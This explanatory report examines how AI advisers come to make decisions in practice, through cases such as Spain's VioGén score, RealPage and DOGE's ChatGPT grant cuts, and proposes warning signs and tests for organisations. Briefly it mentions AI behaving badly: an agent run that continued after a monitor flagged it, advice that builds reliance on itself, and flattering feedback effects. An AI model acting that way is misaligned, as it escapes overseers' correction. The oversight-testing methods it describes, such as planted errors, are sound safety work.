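Reliance is more likely to fade when the adviser raises many false alarms, or when people quickly learn that it was wrong. Experienced users with strong habits may also gradually rely on it less, as Kentucky's judges did, especially if they could be blamed for following its advice.

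People rely more on AI as it improves, because they see it make fewer mistakes. This is partly a good thing, since there are fewer mistakes to catch. But suppose the triage software proposes the wrong category in 50 of every 1,000 cases and doctors catch 90 per cent of these errors, so five get through. A new version makes only five errors per 1,000 cases, but the doctors now see errors so rarely that they catch only 5 per cent of them. About five still get through, so patients are only about as safe as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors.

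## How does advice become the decision in organisations?

Advice becomes the decision in an organisation when following it is quicker and safer for employees than going against it. People who have stopped checking an adviser accept its mistakes because they don't see them. An employee who does see a mistake may still accept it, because rejecting the advice takes time they don't have or exposes them to blame.

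### How a recommendation becomes the default

Advice often starts to become the decision when the workload grows. Suppose the doctors in the triage department have 400 minutes a day to review the software's categories for 80 patients, or five minutes per patient. If the number of patients doubles, that falls to two and a half minutes. Managers might then decide that the software does most of the sorting and halve the total review time, which leaves 75 seconds per patient.

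Managers may also ask doctors to justify in writing any change to the software's category. This discourages careless changes and leaves a record of where the software went wrong. But accepting the category takes one click. If explaining a different one takes three minutes, a doctor with 75 seconds per patient can disagree only by taking time from other patients.

Following the advice can also protect the employee. Suppose a doctor is 60 per cent sure that the software has chosen the wrong category. If she changes it and is mistaken, her managers will blame her. If she accepts it and the software was wrong, she can say that she followed the system. If the personal penalty is 10 for the first mistake and 2 for the second, her expected penalty is 4 for changing the category and 1.2 for accepting it. She would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that the software was wrong for changing the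 category to be safer for her. If both mistakes are equally harmful to the patient, changing it is safer for the patient once she is more than 50 per cent sure.

The software can stay exactly the same throughout. The organisation's rules change, and its users adapt to them.

Blame can also push people away from the advice, as it may have done with Kentucky's bail judges.

Discouraging staff from departing from a system's advice may improve decisions if most departures are mistakes. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by the developers of a Spanish police risk score, argues that statistical methods predict many things, including violence between people, better than professionals' unaided judgement. It advises keeping that judgement out of the estimates, but also describes a compromise in which a professional may adjust the result if they give reasons.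 Managers can find out whether most departures are mistakes only by comparing how cases turned out when staff followed the advice and when they didn't.

The person who signs off on a decision isn't necessarily the one making it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that this depends on whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the AI's output. They also warn that most studies of AI advice measure what people say they do or would do, so evidence of actual delegation is uneven.

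### Spain's VioGén score

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police judge whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is likely to be attacked again. An officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software weights the answers, adds them up and converts the total into a risk level. Officers can raise this level but not lower it, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms.

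An officer who accepts the risk level assigned to a woman also largely decides what protection she gets, because the ministry's current rules, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), make certain protective measures compulsory at each level. A woman at low risk mainly gets follow-up calls, one at higher risk gets police patrols, and one at extreme risk gets protection around the clock.

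Officials say police accept the score about 95 per cent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Eticas gives the same figure but traces it to a 2014 study. It isn't clear whether the officials had a new count or were repeating the old one.

If both figures are right, acceptance was already very high in 2014 and didn't rise over the next ten years. Police and officials told the New York Times that officers were sceptical at first but that the software soon became part of everyday work. If so, the users did change, but apparently early on, and there are no figures on how fast.

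A 95 per cent acceptance rate also doesn't show that officers have stopped thinking. They fill in the form themselves, so their judgement affects the score before they see it. An officer who believes a woman is in danger might record an ambiguous threat as a death threat, and then see no need to change the score. But an officer in a hurry could fill in the form badly and accept a score based on incomplete information. Some women also hold back details out of fear or shame. One woman in southern Spain repeatedly received a low score because she was afraid to tell everything to the officers, some of whom she knew. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme.

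### More cases and less time

The police have had to handle many more cases. Eticas gives annual figures for active cases, meaning those that police are still monitoring, and for their risk levels:

| Year | Active cases | Share at medium risk or above | Approximate number at medium risk or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 52,005 | 5.8% | 3,000 |
| 2018 | 58,498 | 10.6% | 6,200 |
| 2021 | 69,469 | 12.9% | 8,900 |

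The share of cases at medium risk or above more than doubled, according to Eticas's own figures, although Eticas calls the distribution of risk levels stable. The number of cases that need more than routine follow-up almost tripled in six years. By 2026 there were about 109,000 active cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*).

Another possible reason, besides more violence, is that police can now open a case without a complaint from the victim. Such cases make up 25 to 30 per cent of new ones, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). The change probably brings in women whom the police would otherwise have missed, but it also adds to officers' work.

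A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites a 2020 study in which officers seemed to rely on the score more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. This fits the mechanism well, but Eticas had no data on how workload affected women's protection.

Raising a score also creates work, because the officer has to arrange patrols from a force that may have none to spare. Accepting a low score requires little more than a phone call. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) treats the power to raise scores as a safeguard against inaccurate predictions, and considers VioGén likely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. If the 95 per cent figure is right, officers use that safeguard in at most one case in 20.

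### How far a score travels

A score can influence people who never saw the evidence behind it. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the officers accepted this. She won a restraining order a few days later, but her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law says he asked her public lawyer for help and was told the police wouldn't act because her score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after she reported him.

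Judges can use the scores too. In 2016, a judge near Seville denied Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly.

Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 judgment, apparently in the same case, in which the algorithm had rated the risk as low and the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the level below, without further inquiries. If it is the same case, the officers wrongly lowered the software's rating, and the judge may have relied on their decision while believing it was the software's. The mistake would then not simply be a software error that everyone deferred to. This account also conflicts with Eticas' statement that officers can't lower a score. The rule may have changed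 between 2016 and the audit, or officers may have had a way around it.

The homicide figures don't settle how good the scores are. The New York Times found the scores of 98 women who were later killed. Of these women, 55 (56 per cent) had been rated at negligible or low risk, levels that brought little protection. Between 2015 and 2021, 87 to 94 per cent of all active cases had ratings that low, so women with higher scores were killed disproportionately often. This suggests that the score does identify some of the danger. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

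The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to 15 per cent of cases since 2007. Nobody can say how much of this fall is due to VioGén, because Spain changed other policies too and it would be unethical to leave some women unassessed for comparison. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was "among the best things available" (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*). He later told the New York Times that its effectiveness remained unclear, which is compatible with his earlier view because the alternatives may be worse.

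### Who decides when nearly everyone accepts the score

VioGén doesn't learn from the officers who use it, because its formula has fixed weights that experts change only when they release a new version. The score's influence came from the officers and the organisation's rules, without the feedback training that can make a chatbot flatter people.

Because officers accept nearly every score, whoever sets the formula makes much of the decision. Its designers had to choose the score that separates low risk from medium, which in one version was 21.886 points. Eticas reports that the designers chose the cut-offs partly so that few women in danger would get the lowest level, and partly so that the number of women at each level would match the resources available to protect them.

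An officer may read "low risk" as a measure only of the danger to the woman, when it also reflects how many patrols Spain can afford. Rationing police protection may be unavoidable, but if officers misread the level this way, the people dealing with her may all be unaware that the decision was partly about money.

In January 2025, the Spanish government announced VioGén 2, a new version that can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and that requires police to enter more information (The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025)). *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the ministry was preparing another risk protocol after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders. The next government will have to introduce it. Such reviews are a form of control because officials can still correct the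 system.

Researchers at Miguel Hernández University are also testing whether AI techniques would improve the score. Their director says the ministry's "red line" is that an algorithm can't decide on its own (El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026)). This protects the officers' formal authority, but it wouldn't stop them from accepting 95 per cent of a new model's scores as well.

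### RealPage's rent recommendations

VioGén's users came to depend on it in an understaffed police force. RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords, allegedly encouraged landlords to accept them as part of its service. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, mainly on competition grounds, because the software used confidential data from rival landlords. Their complaint also described how the recommendations became the rents that landlords charged.

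According to the complaint, landlords could turn on auto-accept, a feature that applied recommendations within preset limits without individual review. On the ten-level scale of automation, this moves the software from level 5, where it waits for approval, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs people. When property managers did review a recommendation, they had to give a business reason for rejecting it. RealPage's pricing advisers monitored these rejections and could take a disagreement to the manager's superior.

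A local manager who thinks a flat will stand empty at the rent the software recommends could have to argue with both their boss and the software's supplier. Accepting the rent avoids this, and if the flat does stand empty, the manager can blame the software. The manager might still have the same formal authority to set the rent.

But a landlord who defers to the software hasn't necessarily lost control, because deferring can be a deliberate business strategy. A company that owns thousands of flats may buy the software to stop its local managers from offering discounts. Head office has then agreed to move the decision from the local manager to itself and the supplier. The landlord can also profit from following the advice if competitors follow it too, while tenants pay more.

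In the RealPage case, the organisation's rules changed and the system could also learn. The complaint alleged that RealPage trained its models on landlords' data about actual leases. A rent that one landlord accepted could then influence later recommendations, including those to competing landlords, through a feedback loop that VioGén doesn't have.

RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in which the company admitted no liability. The settlement would restrict RealPage's use of competitors' confidential data, allow it to train only on confidential data at least a year old, and place it under a court-appointed monitor. Because of the settlement, no trial tested the department's account of how RealPage discouraged landlords from departing from its recommendations.

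### Wholesale adoption in US agencies

Organisations can also hand over decisions all at once. In 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting body, reviewed grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and culture. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), DOGE then used ChatGPT's answers as the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants.

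ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". It also flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an inclusive experience. An experienced grant officer would probably have questioned some of these answers, but the staff had no established habit of reviewing such cases, so there was no habit to weaken gradually. The organisation's rules changed abruptly, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT learned from the exercise.

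In May 2026, a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers only provided context and didn't taint the final decisions. The court rejected this, ruling that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

The ruling makes it harder for officials to avoid blame by pointing to an AI adviser, at least in court. It also shows why the chatbot's influence is easy to overstate. ChatGPT determined which grants met a very broad criterion, but officials had chosen that criterion and wanted to cancel the grants that met it.

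In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation intended to use Google's Gemini to write federal transport regulations. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, recounts that officials thought Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules only needed to be "good enough".

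A draft is still advice, because an official must approve it before it becomes law. But writing a regulation normally requires staff to decide which evidence matters and which alternatives to reject. If Gemini makes those choices in the first draft, reviewers may see only the evidence and alternatives it kept. Staff feared that their job would become proofreading. Ascher, a lawyer at an advocacy group, argues that courts might strike down rules that an agency had only proofread, though nobody has tested this argument. The report describes a plan, so it can't show how much of any final rule Gemini wrote or how carefully officials checked it.

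Officials can also cite staff cuts as a reason to drop human review altogether. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI systems to do the work and report back.

Rojas was talking about agents, which he said should have minimal access and run unsupervised only in agencies with good risk management and continuous monitoring. At the same event, an official from US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of human review. Rojas's remark is therefore evidence of pressure inside one department, not of a government policy. But it shows how an organisation could move from advice to automation because it has too few reviewers, without finding that the advice has become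 more reliable.

### Prime ministers and a virtual minister

Political leaders use AI advice too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a second opinion, for example asking what others had done and whether he should consider the opposite view. Critics worried that he might come to rely on them too much. His remarks don't show that an answer ever changed a decision. Asking for opposing arguments could also make a leader less dependent on a small circle of aides.

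Unlike a police officer with 100 cases, a head of government has staff who can research an important question and argue about the answer. But many of a leader's decisions have no correct answer that anyone could check the next day. And if the leader consults a chatbot privately, the staff may not know which of the leader's ideas came from it, so they may not know what to challenge.

Diella, an AI system, began in January 2025 as an assistant on the Albanian government's online services website, where it helped people find documents. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a "minister" for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it.

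Diella's role thus grew by public announcement rather than by drift. Its ministerial title is weak evidence of how much it influences decisions. If officials write the criteria for a contract and Diella only checks that bidders have supplied the right documents, it has less power over the outcome than VioGén has over police protection. If it ranks the bids and officials sign the ranking, it has much more.

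### When a score counts as the decision

European law partly recognises that advice can decide an outcome even if someone else signs off on it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having one company calculate a score and another make the formal decision.

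In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such an arrangement in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for more information about the score, it explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the details, and argued that the lender made the decision.

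The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had little protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

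This brings the law closer to measuring how much influence a system actually has. The same formula might count as advice when a lender weighs it against much other evidence, but as a decision when the lender nearly always follows it. A change in lenders' behaviour could therefore be enough to change SCHUFA's legal position, even if its software stayed the same.

The court didn't set an acceptance rate at which advice becomes a decision, and a high rate alone might not be enough. The ruling doesn't ban such scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, with safeguards for the people affected.

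The ruling also doesn't automatically cover VioGén, because Spain handles police data mainly under a separate law. Eticas points out that Spanish rules on automated government decisions applied only where no human was involved. Under such a rule, a few seconds spent by an officer accepting a score can be enough to exempt the system, whereas the SCHUFA test would depend on how much the officer relied on the score.

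## What are the early warning signs?

The most direct warning sign is that reviewers accept more of an AI adviser's wrong recommendations. Organisations can easily miss this because they usually know only the overall acceptance rate, which can stay almost the same while the number of wrong recommendations they accept doubles.

### Why the acceptance rate hides missed errors

Suppose the triage software makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 50 of them are wrong. The doctors accept 98 per cent of the right ones throughout, but the share of wrong ones they accept rises from 40 per cent in the first year to 80 per cent by the third.

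| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 950 | 931 | 931 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 95.1% | 97.1% |

Twice as many errors now reach patients, but the overall acceptance rate has risen by only two percentage points because most recommendations are correct. A manager might reasonably attribute the rise to better software. If the doctors' acceptance of correct recommendations had also fallen slightly, to 96 per cent, the overall rate would be 95.2 per cent, almost the same as at the start.

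The change is even harder to see when the adviser is more accurate. If only five recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the same change in the doctors would raise the overall rate by 0.2 percentage points.

A hospital can measure how often doctors accept wrong AI recommendations by deliberately inserting some, called seeded errors, and counting how many the doctors accept. It can't calculate this rate from ordinary errors, because it knows only about those that doctors caught and those that somebody traced after a patient got worse. If doctors accept 20 of 50 seeded errors one year and 40 of 50 in a later year, they are catching fewer of them.

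### Planting errors on purpose

Airports and laboratories already test people this way. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners spot them. US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for companies that use AI agents to develop AI. Each company would report what share of planted flaws got past both its automated monitors and its human reviewers, and how often its staff overrode deliberately flawed proposals. Pistillo and colleagues say no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what its monitors flag. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command came close, but it used hired testers rather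 than the company's own safety reviewers.

A test needs a fair number of seeded errors. If doctors accept 4 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. If they accept 20 out of 50, the range narrows to 26 to 55 per cent. A hospital can therefore measure a whole department much sooner than it can measure one doctor.

The errors also have to be equally hard to spot each time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short programs with an AI coding agent and planted defects that the supplied checks didn't catch. The share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. A hospital that switched from obvious errors to subtle ones could mistake the lower detection rate for a decline in its doctors' performance.

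People who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual. In the same study, participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. One said the results made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but Pistillo and colleagues also expect tests with planted errors to overstate how many real errors people catch. The trend can still be useful if the hospital always tests the same way. The hospital must also keep the planted errors from affecting patients, for instance by having the software restore the right category as soon as the doctor signs.

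A related method secretly varies which option the adviser favours. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The method tests whether the adviser actually influences decisions, but a hospital could use it ethically only when both options were acceptable.

### Signs to track

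Seeded errors mainly test an adviser's users. The table also covers the system, the organisation's rules and the data, and gives a possible innocent cause for each reading.

| What may have changed | Sign | What to measure | Baseline | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Different answers to a fixed question set | Share of answers that differ from verified ones | Answers at deployment | A new guideline changed the right answer |
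| The system | Advice that increases its own use | Share of recommendations that send users back to the adviser | The first version, and independent experts' advice on the same cases | The cases need follow-up |
| Its users | Acceptance of wrong advice | Share of seeded errors accepted | The same kinds of error in the first months | The new errors are harder to spot |
| Its users | Less time per review | Each reviewer's median time on comparable cases | The same reviewer's early times | A faster screen, or more practice |
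| Its users | Fewer or vaguer reasons for departures | Number of departures, and share with a specific reason | The first months | The adviser makes fewer mistakes |
| Its users | Worse unaided performance | Accuracy with the adviser switched off | The same people before deployment | Harder test cases |
| The organisation's rules | A wider range of tasks | Kinds of decision that use the advice | Uses approved at deployment | Managers tested and approved the new use |
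| The organisation's rules | More permissions | Records the system can read and actions it can take | Permissions at deployment | A planned upgrade |
| The organisation's rules | Slower correction | Time from a reported fault to its repair | The first year | A burst of trivial reports |
| The data | Approval rises while outcomes don't improve | Users' ratings, and what later happened in the same cases | Both figures at deployment | Harder cases arrived, so steady outcomes are an improvement |
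| The data | More of the adviser's own output in the records | Share of training cases that began as its proposals | Records from before deployment | Staff judged each case independently |

The signs are most useful in combination, because one can help rule out an innocent explanation for another. Suppose the median time doctors spend reviewing the software's advice falls from 90 to 60 seconds. If they still catch as many of the errors planted to test them, they have probably just become faster, but if they catch fewer, the hospital should look for a cause. When the software still gives the same answers to a fixed set of test questions and the patients are no sicker, the likely causes are the doctors' habits or a rule that leaves them less time.

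### Time is a better sign than confidence

Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking.

People's confidence was almost useless as a warning sign. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when each person's ratings were compared with each other. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed another, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they caught. A hospital should therefore compare a doctor's ratings with that doctor's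 own past ratings rather than with a colleague's.

Activity logs can be misleading too. People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but they fixed only 28 defects. Often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. People who fixed the defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who treated pauses as idleness could therefore criticise the most careful reviewers.

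An organisation can also compare the time people have with the time a proper review would take. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. If reading a chart in the triage department takes two minutes and doctors have 75 seconds per patient, they can't be reading every chart.

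A review time that suits one version of a system may not suit the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the work for one and 29.6 per cent for the other.

### When people stop giving reasons

The reasons reviewers give for departing from advice can show a change before the number of departures does. A doctor might write "blood pressure falling since arrival" in the first year and "clinical judgement" in the third. The vaguer note could mean that the doctor is looking at the chart less closely, or that the doctor is busy and has learned that nobody reads the notes.

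Staff can also override a system less often because the organisation penalises them for doing so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that staff whose managers judge them on how much work they get through should be able to override a system without harming their careers. Before treating fewer overrides as a sign of trust, a hospital could ask doctors in confidence how often they had accepted the software's category despite disagreeing with it.

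### Testing people without the adviser

Deskilling is hard to see while the adviser is working, so the obvious test is to switch it off for a sample of cases. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose doing this regularly and calculating what they call the human cognitive drift rate:

drift rate = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

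If a doctor sorts 88 per cent of test cases correctly without the software and, 18 months later, sorts 82 per cent correctly, again without it, the drift rate is minus four percentage points a year.

Di Santi and Florida tried their measures only in a simulation, where the drift rate failed to reveal a lack of skill. Simulated workers who always used the AI ended up with very little skill of their own, yet their average drift rate was −0.0004, compared with 0.0001 for those who used it least. Both were tiny compared with the variation between runs. The researchers calculated these rates over a final period, when the heavy users probably had little skill left to lose. A hospital that began testing three years after deployment could likewise miss an earlier decline and conclude that its doctors' skills were stable.

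One proposed measure is a dependency ratio, which divides the AI's accuracy alone by the accuracy of the person and the AI together. For example, if an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time helps a person reach 92 per cent, the ratio is 0.87. Under the proposal, anything from 0.8 to 1 is labelled as dominated by the AI, although these thresholds are meant as rough guides. The ratio doesn't show whether anyone followed the advice. A doctor who ignored the software completely and was also right 80 per cent of the time would have a ratio of 1.

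Asking people about their skills is easier than testing them, but less reliable. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that some worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. But 68 per cent of the about 9,700 Claude users it surveyed for the June 2026 Anthropic Economic Index report said they learned more with AI. People who delegated the most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. The company warns that these are self-assessments and "do not rule out skill erosion".

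### Asking the system the same questions

A fixed set of questions tests the system separately from its users. The hospital stores, say, 200 cases whose categories a panel of senior doctors has verified, and runs the software on them every month. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly defines drift in AI agents as divergence from an explicit reference, such as a goal, plan or policy.

The hospital can also change one detail in a case and check whether the answer changes as it should. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes testing AI judgement in science this way, by keeping a verified reference and introducing a single known error. In triage, the hospital might lower the blood pressure reading in a test case to a dangerous level. If the software assigns the same category, it may be failing to account for important information even though it answers the original case correctly.

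Some test cases should omit information the software needs. Chen and colleagues' self-updating system gradually stopped asking for missing information, and a test with only complete cases wouldn't have revealed this. The hospital should also run the questions through accounts with real memories and personal settings, because a fresh account won't show what a doctor sees after two years of use. The questions must stay out of the training data, or the software could learn those answers while getting worse at others.

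The question set can also help detect advice that leads people to use the adviser more. A recommendation to reassess a patient in an hour sends the doctor back to the software, but it may be good medicine. Reviewers could compare how often the software and independent doctors recommend follow-up in the same cases. They should start with the earliest conversations, because the adviser in Oberman's worked example builds reliance only at the beginning.

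### When approval and outcomes separate

Suppose doctors' average rating of the triage software rises from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5 over two years, while the share of patients whom staff later move to a more urgent category stays at 6 per cent. The doctors like the software more, but it isn't sorting patients any better.

The innocent explanations are that the software became quicker to use, which would deserve a higher rating, or that the hospital saw sicker patients, which would worsen outcomes. To check, the hospital could ask doctors to rate speed and accuracy separately, and compare outcomes for similar patients. Comparing outcomes works only if they are known soon enough, which may not be true of career advice.

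### A wider role

The range of tasks and the list of permissions are the easiest signs to record, because an organisation can write both down on the first day. The triage software might start with permission to read vital signs and propose a category. If, three years later, it can also read doctors' notes and reserve beds, somebody should be able to show who approved each addition and why.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that it completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve. They point out that a company-wide share could hide a line of research in which the AI leads every task, and they therefore propose flagging such cases individually. They also propose that companies list the decisions reserved for people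 and report any that an AI made anyway.

Another proposed measure is how long people take to correct a fault. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. For an adviser that learns from feedback, the equivalent measure would be the time between a doctor reporting a bad pattern and the supplier removing it. If that time grows from two days to two months, the hospital is losing its ability to correct the system, even if the advice is still good.

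### What Anthropic's delegation figures show

One of the few warning signs that a company has tracked publicly is the share of tasks that people hand over completely. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, calls a conversation "directive" if the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. Directive conversations made up 27 per cent of conversations on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, in January 2025, 39 per cent in August and 32 per cent in November (Anthropic, January 2026).

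If the trend from January to August had continued, the November figure would have been about 44 per cent. Anthropic suggests that new features, including memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still thinks the underlying trend is towards delegation, but that the August figure made the shift look faster than it was.

The March 2026 edition found that collaborative use had risen slightly again by February, but the mix of users had also changed. Coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations, and newer users were bringing more personal questions. Coding was moving from the chat service to other products, so delegation could fall in the chat figures while it grew elsewhere. Anthropic also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to delegate whole tasks. If people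 came to rely on Claude more over time, we would expect the opposite, and auto-approval does rise among experienced Claude Code users. However, people who were unhappy with Claude may have left, which could skew the comparison between older and newer users.

In the June edition, the latest, Claude had on average 0.37 points more autonomy, on a scale from 1 to 5, in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat service and its Cowork product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Much of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. Moving people to a different product may therefore change how much they delegate, even if the model stays the same.

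None of these figures measures whether people checked the result. Someone can delegate a whole report and then read every line, or exchange 13 messages without thinking about any of them. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a user who described long conversations made up mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

### Do any of the signs predict harm?

There seems to be no study that follows an AI adviser from a warning sign to a later harm, so the signs have not been shown to predict harm. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) write that most work on overseeing AI either uses artificial tasks and indirect measures or is largely conceptual.

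Tests that use seeded (deliberately planted) errors or fixed questions rely least on prediction because they measure failures directly. If doctors accept 80 per cent of seeded errors, they will presumably accept many real errors of the same kind. If doctors perform worse without the software, that is also a loss in itself, though it harms patients only if the software fails or doctors need the lost skill to catch its mistakes.

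The evidence on review time is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues linked review time to missed defects in the same task, but they didn't test whether a fall in review time one month leads to more missed errors the next. They also found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, a hospital that tests its doctors just after a publicised mistake may overestimate how well they will catch errors later.

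The GPT-4o update is some evidence that a gap between approval and outcomes is a warning sign, but one case can't show how often that sign would be a false alarm. Oberman's model is the main reason to count advice that increases its own use as a warning sign. A system with a wider range of tasks and more permissions can do more damage when it makes a mistake, but nobody has shown that it is more likely to make one.

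Organisations could start to fill this gap with records they already partly keep. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether a person reviewed each AI-generated output, what defects were found, how serious they were and when someone found them. A hospital that kept such a log for several years could check whether serious errors were later more common in departments where review times had fallen than in other departments.

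## Why is slow change harder to detect than sudden failure?

Slow change is harder to detect because each step can be smaller than the random error in the test meant to catch it. Organisations also often judge each step against the one before, so their standard falls along with the adviser's performance.

### Half a point per release

Suppose the triage software proposes the right category in 90 per cent of cases, and each new release is half a percentage point less accurate than the last. The supplier tests every release on 1,000 fresh cases and compares its accuracy with that of the previous release.

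Chance affects each result. Software that is right 90 per cent of the time will get about 900 of the 1,000 cases right, but 890 or 910 would be unremarkable. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For the difference between the first two versions, it is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 + 0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0136

or about 1.4 percentage points, so the real loss of half a point is only about 0.4 standard errors. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, the supplier raises an alarm if the new release scores at least 1.64 standard errors worse, which would happen by chance in 5 per cent of comparisons between equally good releases. The test will catch the half-point loss about one time in ten.

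After twelve releases, the software is right 84 per cent of the time, six points below the frozen baseline. That drop is about 4 standard errors, so the same test almost always detects it.

| Release | True accuracy | Chance of an alarm, compared with the previous release | Chance of an alarm, compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 88% | 10% | 41% |
| 8 | 86% | 9% | 87% |
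| 12 | 84% | 9% | 99% |

If the software had lost all six points in one release, comparing it with the previous release would have worked just as well, because the previous release would have come before any of the decline.

A bigger test would need about 45,000 cases per release to detect a half-point loss four times out of five. Running both releases on the same 1,000 cases needs far fewer cases and reduces the effect of chance, since a hard case is hard for both. Suppose the new release gets 25 cases wrong that the old one got right, and 20 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss of five cases, or half a point, is then about 0.7 standard errors, and the test would detect a loss of that size a little under one time in five.

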